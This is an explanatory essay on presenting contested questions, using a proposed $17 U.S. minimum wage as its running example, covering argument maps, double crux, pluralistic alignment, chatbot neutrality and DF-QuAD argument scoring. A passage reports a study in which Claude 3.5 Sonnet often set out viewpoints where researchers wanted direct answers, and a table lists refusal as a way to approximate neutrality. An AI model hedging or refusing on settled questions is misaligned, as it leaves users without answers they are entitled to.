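# Presenting contested questions as structured disagreement instead of a single verdict

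## What it means to lay out a disagreement

A contested question is one on which informed people still disagree, because the evidence is incomplete, their values differ, or both. Someone answering such a question can give a verdict, which states one conclusion as the right one, or a structured disagreement, which sets out the main positions, the reasons for and objections to each, and what divides them. Teachers, reporters and encyclopedia editors have long faced this choice. Companies that build AI chatbots now face it too, since people ask chatbots contested questions and the companies can train them to answer either way.

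One example is the question of whether Congress should raise the U.S. federal minimum wage to $17 an hour. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) describes the dispute over the minimum wage's effect on jobs as one of the oldest and most polarized in labor economics. The federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and Kolhatkar (2026), in *Step One for the New Congress*, argued that the Congress arriving in January should start by raising it. Most of the figures below come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of bills for Congress. CBO's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) covers a bill that would have raised the minimum in yearly steps to $17 by July 2029.

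### One question, four answers

One example of a verdict is that Congress should raise the minimum wage to $17 because most low-wage workers would earn more and fewer families would live in poverty. A reader who trusts the source can act on this short answer, but anyone else has little basis for judging it and cannot tell how an opponent would reply.

A pro-con list, using CBO's estimates for 2029, brings the opponent in:

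- For: most of the 8.9 million workers who would otherwise earn less than $17 would get a raise. About 0.4 million fewer people would live in poverty.
- Against: about 0.7 million more people would be without a job. Prices would rise, above all for things like restaurant meals.

A two-column list shows both sides but not how the entries relate to one another. For example, it doesn't show whether higher prices are an objection to the whole policy or only to the claim that low-wage workers would end up better off. Readers may also count the entries, so a writer can make one side look stronger by adding two weak ones.

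An argument map supplies the connections. It is a diagram that links claims to the reasons that support them and the objections that count against them. Here is a small one in words, with indentation in place of the lines:

- Congress should raise the minimum wage to $17.
  - *Because* most low-wage workers would earn more, *and* (unstated) Congress should raise the pay of low-wage workers when the cost is acceptable.
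  - *Because* better-paid workers quit less often and so produce more, *and* (unstated) Congress should favor measures that make workers more productive.
  - *However*, some low-wage workers would lose their jobs, *and* (unstated) the harm to them outweighs the gain to those who keep working.
    - *Because* employers who must pay more will raise prices, sell less and need fewer people. (This supports the claim about lost jobs.)
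    - *However*, some employers have enough bargaining power to hold pay below the competitive level, *and* such employers may hire more people, not fewer, when the minimum rises. (This counts against the claim about lost jobs.)

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes these conventions, which Princeton students learned to use. Each box in a diagram holds a claim, a single statement that someone could accept or reject. A reason is a set of claims under a green bracket marked "because", and an objection is a set of claims under a red bracket marked "however". Two claims go under the same bracket when neither supports the conclusion without the other. For example, the claim that most workers would earn more supports the bill only when combined with the claim that Congress ought to raise their pay, and the second claim alone does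 not support $17. Refuting either claim therefore defeats the whole reason. The point about workers quitting less often would survive, because it supports the conclusion independently and has its own bracket.

Cullen and colleagues draw a dashed border around unstated premises, which are assumptions an argument needs but its author didn't write down. People usually omit a premise because it seems obvious to them, and many premises that seem obvious are value judgments. In the map above, the stated premises are all claims about what would happen, while the unstated ones all concern what Congress ought to do or whose loss matters more. Supplying a missing premise takes some charity. A careless mapmaker could have written that raising wages never justifies losing even one job, which few opponents of the bill believe, and the objection would have looked much weaker than it is.

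The last line of the map shows a relationship that a pro-con list would lose. A list would probably put employers' bargaining power, which economists call monopsony power, in the "for" column. But it only weakens one objection to raising wages, the loss of jobs, so a reader who never worried about that can skip it. The map doesn't show how strong each link is. The software that Cullen and colleagues used lets people thicken a line to show stronger support. Without some such mark, branches of equal size can create false balance, the presentation of positions as equally supported when the evidence favors one.

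The fourth kind of answer gives the claims that are cruxes. If someone changed their mind about a crux, they would also change their mind about the main question. For the minimum wage, the answer might read: "People who disagree about a $17 minimum mostly disagree about how many jobs it would eliminate and how to weigh the workers who would gain pay against those who would lose work." This is much shorter than the map and leaves out the point about workers quitting, on the guess that hardly anyone's position depends on it.

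### The two cruxes of the minimum wage

How many jobs a minimum-wage increase eliminates is a question of fact, and economists have studied it for nearly a century. They now usually measure the effect with the own-wage elasticity. As Dube and Zipperer's *Minimum wage own-wage elasticity repository* (2025) explains, this compares two effects of an increase on the same group of workers: the percentage change in how many of them have jobs is divided by the percentage change in their average pay. An elasticity of −0.13 means that when the increase raises a group's average wage by 10 percent, the group's employment falls by 1.3 percent.

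That figure of −0.13 is the median of the 72 published studies collected in *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024), which calls the effect fairly modest. Neumark and Shirley also gathered the published American studies and found a "clear preponderance of negative estimates". The two conclusions are compatible, since a median of −0.13 is itself negative. Neumark and Shirley were asking which way most estimates point, while Dube and Zipperer were asking how large they are. Part of the disagreement disappears once people ask how many jobs a raise would eliminate instead of whether it would eliminate any.

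Economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, partly because they measure employment differently. An influential 2019 study by Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer examined 138 minimum-wage increases between 1979 and 2016 and found no overall loss of jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reran the analysis and objected to one of its measures, employment divided by the state's population at the time. Suppose a state loses 1 percent of its jobs and 2 percent of its people after an increase. The ratio of jobs to people rises even though jobs were lost. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez held population constant or used plain job counts, they found significant losses. Dube compared states that raised their minimum with states that did not, and found that restaurant employment per head differed by only 0.3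 percent on average over 2023–2025. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 3 percent to a gain of about 3 percent, so a modest loss remains possible. The objection about population may also apply to this estimate, because it uses employment per head.

In its online calculator, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, CBO acknowledges that many studies find little or no effect on employment and many others find substantial losses. It still has to choose a number, and for the $17 bill its average estimate was a loss of 0.7 million jobs. It also published the spread, with a one-third chance of a loss between zero and 0.5 million, a one-third chance of a loss between 0.5 and 1.4 million, and a one-third chance of either a larger loss or a gain.

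Now suppose everyone accepted the estimate of 0.7 million lost jobs. CBO estimated that over ten years affected workers would gain $238 billion in higher pay and lose $86 billion through lost employment. One reader adds up the pay of low-wage workers and sees a large net gain. Another notices that the losses fall on a smaller group, disproportionately young and less educated, and that losing a whole wage is worse than missing a raise. Both have read the report correctly, and more research on employment would not resolve their disagreement, so how to weigh gains against losses is a separate crux.

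### The double crux procedure

This use of the word "crux" comes from a conversation technique. Sabien (2017) described it in *Double crux*, posted on the reasoning forum LessWrong on behalf of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organization that runs reasoning workshops. In his example, one person believes statement A, that middle school students should wear uniforms, and the other denies it. Together they look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about. The believer would give up A if B turned out to be false, and the doubter would accept A if B turned out to be true. Sabien's candidate for B is that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes.

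B should be more concrete than A and easier to check. If it is not, the pair start again from B and look for a C that it depends on, then a D, until they reach something research could settle. Economists have gone through similar steps with the minimum wage, from whether to raise it, to how many jobs an increase would eliminate, to which population figure to use as the denominator.

CFAR's handbook breaks the procedure into five steps:

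1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, say 60 percent against 90 percent.
2. Make it specific, by defining terms and choosing test cases.
3. Look for cruxes, each person alone at first, then by comparing lists.
4. Imagine B settled each way, and check whether one's view of A would really move.
5. Repeat.

In Sabien's later handbook chapter, also called *Double Crux*, a pair succeed when they accept the same if-then statements, for example that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not if they don't. The goal is not for the pair to agree on whether schools should have uniforms.

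People who use the procedure need to be able to consider that they might be wrong, to assume good faith, and to be curious. They also need to believe that almost any well-defined question has a true answer, a condition that suits questions of fact better than questions of value. Two parents could agree on how uniforms affect bullying and still disagree about how much a child's freedom to choose clothes is worth. Some beliefs also have no single crux. Sabien allows for a person whose view rests on eight reasons, any five of which would be enough to sustain it, so no single finding would change that person's mind.

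A supporter of the $17 minimum wage might give it up only if it eliminated two million jobs, while an opponent might accept it only if it eliminated fewer than 100,000. Both could believe CBO's estimate of 0.7 million and still disagree. They have no factual double crux at that number, and their thresholds differ because their values do. A fair test of whether a crux is about facts or values is to fix the number and see whether the argument continues.

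Sabien called the method preliminary and wrote that it had "yet to receive formal study". It also assumes two people in the same conversation, who can correct each other about what would change their minds, whereas someone writing a statement of cruxes for strangers has to guess.

### Four sorts of question

Structured disagreement does not suit every question. The minimum wage dispute contains all four of the sorts that matter here.

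| Sort of question | Example | What could end the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | What is the federal minimum wage now? | Looking it up |
| Open fact | How many jobs would a $17 minimum cost? | Better data or better methods |
| Value | Does one lost job outweigh raises for a dozen other workers? | Reflection or persuasion, but no measurement |
| Mixture | Should Congress raise the minimum to $17? | Progress on both the facts and the values |

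When a fact is settled, an answer should state it. Setting out "positions" on whether the current federal minimum wage is $7.25 would mislead readers. When a fact is open, an answer should give a range and indicate which parts of it are likelier, as CBO's forecast does. On a question of value, experts can clarify the options but have no special authority to choose among them. Most political questions mix these kinds of question, so it is useful to separate them first.

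People can also disagree about whether the evidence settles a question. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez quote a 2024 handbook chapter in which Dube and Lindner wrote that modern methods "correctly show a null effect" of minimum wages on employment. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reply that the same methods, properly applied, show that higher minimum wages reduce employment. Each pair writes as though the evidence, read properly, already points one way, while CBO treats the matter as uncertain. Anyone laying out this disagreement first has to decide whether the evidence settles the question and, if so, which pair is right.

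### Polarization and effect size

Much of the case for structured disagreement concerns divided publics, and researchers measure division in two ways. Opinion polarization is the distance between groups' views on an issue. If Democrats on average favored a minimum wage of $18 and Republicans one of $11, the distance would be $7. Affective polarization is dislike of people on the other side, however close or far apart the two sides' views are. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They subtract each person's rating of the other party from that person's rating of their own.

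People's views and their feelings about opponents can change separately. Readers of a good argument map might keep their views on wages but think better of their opponents, or they might converge on $15 and dislike each other as much as ever. A change of opinion also doesn't necessarily reduce polarization. If an article persuaded both parties to add $2 to the figure they favored, it would change nearly everybody's mind, but the gap between the parties would still be $7.

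Studies of reasoning and of polarization use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into an effect size, written *d*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. Cullen and colleagues gave students a logic test at the start and end of a term. Students in their argument-mapping seminar gained 2.6 questions on average, while students outside it gained 0.48. Dividing the difference of 2.12 questions by the standard deviation of individual gains, about 3 questions, gives a *d* of 0.71. If gains follow a bell curve, this means that the average seminar student improved more than about three quarters of the comparison group. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

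The effect size depends on the choice of standard deviation. The students' scores on the first test varied more than their gains did, with a standard deviation of 4.1. Dividing the same 2.12 questions by 4.1 gives an effect of about 0.5.

### Where argument diagrams come from

Cullen and colleagues trace argument diagrams to the teaching of logic in the nineteenth century. Richard Whately's textbook *Elements of Logic* (first published in 1826) taught students to start from a conclusion, work back through the statements that support it, and draw the result as a tree. In 1913 the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published charts for trial lawyers, with symbols for testimony, circumstances and the inferences that lead from them to the fact in dispute. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), separated a claim from the data behind it and from the "warrant",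 the often unstated general rule that justifies the step from data to claim. Around 1970 the planning theorists Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed "issue-based information systems", which link a question to several competing positions and each position to arguments. Software later made large diagrams practical, and *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies in higher education, reports that they have become a prominent teaching tool in recent decades. Chaudoin, Shapiro and Tingley (2017), in *Revolutionizing Teaching and Research with a Structured Debate Platform*, describe Kialo, a website where users post arguments for and against a thesis, then arguments for and against each of those, to any depth. One seminar of 15 doctoral students used it to debate whether foreign aid harms international security, and produced 122 claims in a week.

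The purpose changed from taking apart one author's reasoning, as Whately's students and the students at Princeton did, to collecting the reasoning of many people who disagree, as Kunz and Rittel's systems and Kialo's trees do. Evidence that the first exercise is good for students does not necessarily apply to the second.

### Three claims to test

Advocates of structured disagreement expect three benefits from it. The most modest is better reasoning, meaning that people who use the format understand arguments better, spot missing premises and draw sounder conclusions. Researchers can measure this with a logic test or a blind-graded essay, using a comparison group that studied or read something else.

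Whether the format also reduces polarization is a separate question. Better reasoning might even work against this, since people who get good at analyzing arguments may use the skill to defend what they already believed. Testing for an effect on polarization requires measuring the views of people on both sides, and their feelings about each other, before and after they use the format.

The third claim is that the format treats people with different values fairly. It does so if the answer includes all the reasonable positions, a property AI researchers call Overton pluralism, and if people on each side find their own position described in terms they would accept. An account of the minimum wage could meet this test for both union organizers and restaurant owners even if neither group learned anything, changed its mind, reasoned differently or came to like the other more.

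## Arguments for and against withholding a verdict

Experiments can show how readers react to a structured disagreement, but not whether a writer owes them one. People were arguing about that long before chatbots existed, mostly in political philosophy and in disputes over what teachers may tell a class.

### Hearing the other side

The best-known case for laying out positions is in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that even if an accepted opinion is true, people will hold it as a "dead dogma" if nobody disputes it, forgetting the reasons for it and eventually much of its meaning. Outside mathematics, he thought, the truth depends on a balance between conflicting reasons, so a person who doesn't know the other side's reasons has no ground for preferring either opinion. For example, someone who supports a $17 minimum wage without ever having heard that it might eliminate jobs could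 be right only by luck.

Mill also thought people had to hear the other side from those who believed it and would "do their very utmost" for it, not just from their own teachers with the refutations attached. If a true opinion had no opponents left, he wanted people to imagine some and supply them with the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. A chatbot that writes every branch of an argument map is at best this kind of devil's advocate, a substitute for the believers Mill wanted people to hear.

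Mill's case for hearing opposing views doesn't require withholding a verdict. He thought students of astronomy should learn why the Earth-centered theory fails, but he didn't want astronomers to leave the question open. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow, and thought humanity's well-being could almost be measured by that number. A verdict followed by the strongest objections to it would give him most of what he asked for, so the case for omitting the verdict needs a different argument.

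### Respect for readers, and the reach of one source

One argument for withholding a verdict is that it respects the reader's own judgment. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the moral case for neutrality, which is that it leaves people free to decide, recognizes that values conflict and gives every viewpoint equal respect. This is persuasive on questions of value. If a policy raises total pay but puts some people out of work, a reader who cares more about the lost jobs has made no error for a chatbot to correct. The argument is much less persuasive on questions of fact, because telling a reader what the evidence supports is not disrespectful. Readers may also want an opinion. Fisher and colleagues note that people often prefer models that reinforce their own views, and that some may see attempts at neutrality as censorship.

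The other argument is about scale. If a hundred million people ask the same chatbot about wages, its mistakes push them all in the same direction, whereas newspaper columnists make different mistakes and each misleads only their own readers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites a related worry about "algorithmic monocultures", in which many decision makers rely on the same system. It also reports signs that training a model to be a helpful assistant narrows the range of opinions it expresses. The paper compares the spread of models' answers to survey questions with that of Americans' answers, using a measure on which 0 means identical. For Google's small model Gemma, the distance was 0.36 before this training and 0.52 after it.

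Fisher and colleagues point out that a model can still influence people who know about its slant, so telling users about the slant doesn't solve the problem. Laying out the competing positions should help more, but that account can be slanted too. If a popular chatbot always left employers' bargaining power out of its account of the minimum wage, all its readers would miss the same point, and they might be less suspicious of a summary that seems even-handed than of an open opinion.

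### Trusting a competent judge

Many readers can't weigh the arguments that a structured disagreement gives them. Few people could say whether economists should divide employment by the current population or hold population constant, and showing them both sides doesn't help them choose. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it is often more rational for a layperson in this position to defer to an expert than to work the matter out alone. Experts defer to each other too, as in a physics paper Hardwig discussed, which had 99 authors, none of whom could have produced or fully checked it alone.

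Mill anticipated this objection. He imagined an opponent who said that ordinary people don't need to know the answer to every criticism, as long as somebody does. He replied that the specialists must still hear the criticisms in their strongest form, which requires that people be free to publish them. This is a good defense of free speech, but it would allow economists to argue among themselves and then give everyone else the result. Mill disliked such arrangements, which he compared to the Catholic Church letting its clergy, but not ordinary believers, read heretical books, but he offered little help to readers who have the books and can't follow them.

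Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) lists evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree, such as their track records, their financial interests and the opinions of other experts. A novice may also notice that one expert has answered every objection while the other has ignored several, which a good argument map makes easy to see. Goldman warned against simply counting the experts on each side, because ten experts who agree provide little more evidence than one if nine of them are repeating what the other said. A writer can supply some of this evidence in a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence describing how much evidence or expert support each position has. This gives inexpert readers much of the benefit of a verdict without presenting the dispute as settled.

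Philosophers call a dispute between equally capable people "peer disagreement." In an example from David Christensen (2007), two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have the same record at arithmetic, so Christensen thinks each should become much less confident. Thomas Kelly thinks the friend who reasoned correctly has better grounds and needn't lose as much confidence. The two views have much the same result for a third person at the table, who can't tell which friend reasoned correctly without redoing the sum. A chatbot reporting on a dispute between equally able economists is usually in the third person's position and has little basis for a confident verdict. The argument fails when the parties aren't peers, as when a cancer researcher disagrees with a tobacco company's spokesman.

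Silence can also do harm. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, imagines a world in which only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker learns that he has lung cancer and asks why nobody warned him. His doctor replies, "You never asked." Tillson concludes that people who know something this important have a duty to volunteer it. He calls such claims "momentous propositions", meaning that it would be harmful to be wrong about them or not to have heard of them. An even-handed list of arguments about smoking would be only a little better than the doctor's silence.

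### Which questions deserve it

Most people on either side of this dispute would accept that some questions call for a verdict and others do not, but they disagree about how to tell them apart. Education theorists have worked on this for decades, because teachers must decide which questions to present to a class as open. *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) describes the main proposals. Charles Bailey (1971) counted a question as controversial if a number of people disagree about it. Robert Dearden (1981) counted it as controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it that are not "contrary to reason". Dearden's test is now known as the epistemic criterion, and Michael Hand published its best-known defense in 2008. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy prefer a political version of Bailey's test, because they want students to practice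 the debates that matter in public life, even when some of the positions are irrational.

If disagreement alone makes a question open, even settled facts can qualify. In 2014, eighth graders in California received an assignment on whether the Holocaust happened or was propaganda invented for political and financial gain. Bailey's criterion would allow this assignment because Holocaust deniers exist, while Hand's would not, because nobody can reasonably deny the Holocaust given the evidence. A defender of Bailey could require a minimum number of dissenters, but then a successful misinformation campaign could turn any fact into an open question.

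Hand argues that teachers who stay neutral whenever people disagree will teach students that consensus, not evidence, justifies belief. Tillson finds this unconvincing, as do Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith. A math teacher who sets a problem without giving the answer doesn't lead anyone to think there is no answer. Hand also argues that teachers without special authority can persuade students of an unsettled claim only by non-rational means. Tillson replies that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable, and that a teacher could present such evidence honestly. He still accepts the epistemic criterion for momentous propositions, because false beliefs about them do harm.

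Warnick and Smith propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which teachers say which position they find most reasonable, explain why, and ask students to consider how it might be wrong. Tillson worries that a teacher who argues for a view at length will push students toward it, whatever the teacher intends. The worry is greater for a chatbot with a hundred million users. In a later paper, *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023), Tillson suggests a less all-or-nothing approach, in which schools should encourage students to be as confident in a claim as the available evidence warrants. This approach suits open questions of fact, such as how many jobs a $17 minimum wage would eliminate.

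On questions of value, the criteria sometimes give the same result. People disagree about whether one lost job outweighs raises for a dozen other workers, and neither answer is contrary to reason, so both Bailey and Hand would leave the question open. The criteria give different results when one side thinks the other's values are indefensible. In *Should We Teach Homosexuality as a Controversial Issue?*, Hand argued that moral objections to homosexual acts are rationally indefensible, and that teachers therefore should not present the question as open. *Some topics are not open to debate*, published by Tes, reported his similar complaint about classroom materials on bullying. The epistemic criterion therefore allows verdicts on questions of value as well as fact. Bailey's criterion would keep the question about homosexuality open wherever enough people object, and close it when their number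 fell, even without a new argument.

Some of the teachers Hess and McAvoy studied thought that same-sex marriage was a closed question and that opposing it was like racism. Bertucio observes that opponents of same-sex marriage regard calling the question closed as one more move in an ongoing dispute. Gregory, in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, would have teachers direct how students inquire and leave the conclusion to them. He would even let students investigate how to frame the question. That could work in a semester-long course, but it offers less to someone who wants a few paragraphs from a chatbot. Hand (2025), in *Revisited*, surveys the objections to his 2008 article and continues to defend it.

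### When people disagree about what counts as a reason

Hand's criterion works only if people can agree on what is contrary to reason. Dearden used "reason" to mean the knowledge, standards and methods of checking that a society has developed so far. Bertucio thinks this definition is mostly adequate for science but not for morality. He follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that rival moral positions today start from premises that people have no shared way to compare. If so, someone who declares a moral question closed is only stating a preference, and the majority of educators, or the loudest of them, will decide what students may debate. Dearden's definition also doesn't account for bad standards. A society whose accepted standards supported racial segregation could have counted segregation as reasonable.

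Robert Fogelin's "The Logic of Deep Disagreements" (1985) describes disagreements that argument cannot resolve. Ordinary arguments work, he thought, because the two sides share background beliefs and ways of settling things. Economists who disagree about the minimum wage, for example, still accept payroll data. In a deep disagreement, people are divided by the background itself. One of Fogelin's examples was abortion. Two people could agree on the biology, and agree that killing a person is wrong, yet disagree about whether a fetus is a person because they have different pictures of what a person is. Giving more reasons won't help, because each side's reasons persuade only people who share its picture of a person. Fogelin allowed that other forms of persuasion might still change someone's mind.

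If he is right, the double crux procedure will fail on deep disagreements, because the pair will never reach a claim they both know how to check. An argument map could still show them where their shared premises end. A verdict would rest on one of the two worldviews, and people who held the other would have no reason to accept it. But it is hard to know when a disagreement is deep. For example, people who give up on resolving the minimum wage debate because they see it as a clash of worldviews would miss how much of it concerns elasticities.

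Bertucio shows that somebody has to judge what is reasonable, but the epistemic criterion can still be better than counting opinions. Hand's criterion requires anyone who wants to treat a question as settled to explain why the opposing arguments fail, and others can check that explanation, whereas a poll is enough under Bailey's. Dearden himself conceded that serious people can disagree about whether a question is controversial, and he had no solution.

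### Three kinds of pluralism

AI researchers have run into the same problem in work on pluralistic alignment, the aim of building AI systems that serve people with differing values instead of one averaged set of preferences. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things that "pluralistic" can mean:

- *Overton pluralism*: the answer contains all the reasonable positions. Asked about a $17 minimum wage, the model sets out the case for it, the case against it and any other reasonable view, such as that states should decide.
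- *Steerable pluralism*: the model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user chooses, for example that of a union organizer or a restaurant owner.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as some population does. If 60 percent of Americans favored $17, the model would favor it in about 60 of every 100 conversations.

Only Overton pluralism produces a structured disagreement. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each user a single verdict, chosen partly by chance. Such a model can also be right about the population as a whole while misrepresenting each group within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two equally sized groups, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but still predicts the correct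 total of 50 percent.

The name "Overton pluralism" comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues define the window for a question as the set of all reasonable answers to it. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The first condition resembles Hand's criterion, and the second resembles Bailey's. Because either condition is enough, a scientific hypothesis with some early evidence counts as reasonable even if it has no public following, and so does the belief that the Earth is 6,000 years old in a country where many people hold it, although the evidence against it is decisive. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to add other restrictions, for instance for safety. Developers could use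 such a restriction to exclude the belief about the Earth's age, but they would then be deciding for themselves what is reasonable.

Measuring the window requires more decisions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and dropping those with too little support. Suppose 12 percent of Americans wanted to abolish the minimum wage. Abolition would be inside the window if the threshold were 10 percent, but outside it if the threshold were 15 percent. A survey in another country might give a different result. Sorensen and colleagues also consider using expert annotators, but note that this is hard to scale.

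Wu and Bodhwani argue that nobody can test a claim of pluralism without knowing whose judgments define success. They reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and found only four that studied Overton pluralism against a clearly specified group of real people. All four used one general population, and none looked at particular countries or subgroups. Benchmarks such as OvertonScore, which measures how many viewpoints an answer covers, therefore depend on an earlier choice of whom to ask. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn Overton window can lead to false balance. They propose stating how much support or certainty each position has, though they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do this.

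### Neutrality by degrees

No way of drawing the window is neutral, and Fisher and colleagues argue that nothing else is neutral either. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. The midpoint between two positions is another position, so a compromise minimum wage of $12 would be a third policy, not a neutral one. Saying nothing tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. No one can confirm that an answer was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden. Language models also learn from slanted data and from human raters with their own opinions. Because their output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

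Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways developers can still approximate it. The table applies them to the question of a $17 minimum wage.

| Approximation | What happens when someone asks about $17 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The model mentions only that the minimum is now $7.25 | The figure can look like an endorsement |
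| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all the reasonable positions | Someone has to define "reasonable", and the answer gets long |
| Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The answer can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | Users in Texas and California get the same answer | The model can't tailor its answers |
| Reflective neutrality | The model shares the user's own leaning | The user hears fewer opposing views |
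| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different leanings | Most current models lean the same way, to the left |

Reasonable pluralism is close to what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism. Fisher and colleagues rate it well for usefulness, fairness and the user's freedom, but poorly for clarity and safety.

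The argument that perfect neutrality is impossible is a weaker objection to structured disagreement than to silence. A chatbot that says nothing about the minimum wage leaves existing opinion as it is, while one that explains the less popular side's best arguments gives that side a hearing it might not otherwise get. Even without perfect neutrality, some answers are less slanted than others. People can compare them, for example, by maximum equal approval, a standard that favors answers both sides approve of to a similarly high degree.

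Fisher and colleagues also had to decide which questions deserve a direct answer. They wrote 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and judged that a model should answer questions about them directly. Of two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 64.6 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its answers. Claude's answers were too cautious only if the researchers were right to treat human rights as a settled question of value, and they describe their choices of the desired response as subjective.

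### Turning a map back into a verdict

A reader with an argument map may still want to know which side is stronger. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) show how to calculate this in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, then gives each one a base score between 0 and 1 for how strong it is on its own. A fixed formula, usually DF-QuAD (Antonio Rago and colleagues, 2016), combines the scores.

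DF-QuAD first combines all the supporters of a claim into one number, *s*, and all its attackers into another, *a*. Both use the same rule. For arguments with strengths v₁ to vₙ:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

If there are no arguments, F is 0. The claim's base score, v₀, then moves up or down according to which number is larger:

- If s = a, the final strength is v₀.
- If s > a, the final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a).
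- If a > s, the final strength is v₀ − v₀(a − s).

In a map with several levels, the calculation starts at the outermost arguments and works inward, so a well-answered objection has less effect on the main claim. Freedman and colleagues label a claim true if its final strength is above 0.5.

Suppose the claim that Congress should raise the minimum wage to $17 starts at 0.5. The arguments that most low-wage workers would earn more (0.8) and that workers would quit less often (0.5) support it. The argument that some low-wage workers would lose their jobs (0.6) opposes it. The supporting arguments combine to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the opposing argument's 0.6. The claim therefore ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

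Suppose the model adds a second attacker, the argument that employers would cut low-paid positions, and also scores it 0.6. This only rewords the first objection, but the attackers now combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and the claim falls to 0.53. A third version would bring the attackers to 0.936 and the claim to 0.482, changing the verdict from true to false without any new information about the minimum wage. The extra objections should count for almost nothing, like Goldman's nine experts who repeat the tenth, but the formula treats every argument as independent.

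Giving each side the same number of arguments doesn't prevent duplicates. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web version of the system that generates up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument, always in equal numbers. If one side has a single good argument, a model that must produce four may well reword it. *Guided Reasoning* (Betz, 2024) describes a different system that checks its lists of pros and cons for redundancy before judging them. It then asks a language model how plausible each claim is, working from the outermost arguments inward and ignoring those already found implausible. The redundancy check helps with duplicates, but the result still depends on sorting the arguments correctly into pros and cons. In Betz's sample run, about a man who wants a cheap and reliable car, the system lists the high price of Mercedes cars as a reason to buy one.

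The starting score also matters. Freedman and colleagues illustrate their method with the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. With one supporting argument scored at 0.85 and one attacking argument at 0.70, the claim gets a final score of 0.75. The same two arguments would have raised a neutral starting score of 0.5 to only 0.575. The claim must have started at about 0.7, so most of the confidence in the verdict came from the starting score. In their experiments, the method was about as accurate as simpler ways of prompting a model, but the test questions were factual and medical ones with known answers. The results can't show whether the method gives the right score on a question like what Congress should do, which has no answer key.

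On a question like the minimum wage, the base scores contain value judgments. A score of 0.6 for the objection about lost jobs reflects both how many jobs someone expects to disappear and how much they care. The advantage over an ordinary verdict is that readers can see and change the score. In Dejl and colleagues' app, users can rescore an argument with a slider or add their own, and the app recalculates the result. They can also use the formula to look for a crux. In the original example, with two supporting arguments and one attacking argument, the claim stays above 0.5 until the objection about lost jobs reaches 0.9. Two people who score that objection at 0.6 and 0.95 can therefore agree on everything else in the map and still reach opposite verdicts.

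## Classroom studies of argument mapping

Most research on whether argument maps improve reasoning has taken place in college courses. Typically, students take a reasoning test, spend a semester learning to make maps, and take a similar test at the end. They usually do better the second time. But people also improve because they have seen a similar test before, spent another semester in college, or had a good teacher, so it is hard to tell how much the maps helped.

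### The Princeton seminar

Cullen and colleagues ran one of the more careful studies. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 Princeton freshmen took their twelve-week seminar, in seven classes of fifteen. In a typical three-hour session, students worked in twos and threes to map passages from philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", while three instructors walked around helping. Students then mapped new passages as homework, which took about five and a half hours a week. They got comments on their drafts, revised them, and got more comments on the finished maps. The instructors rarely explained what a reading meant, because earlier research suggested that people learn more from explanations they work out for themselves.

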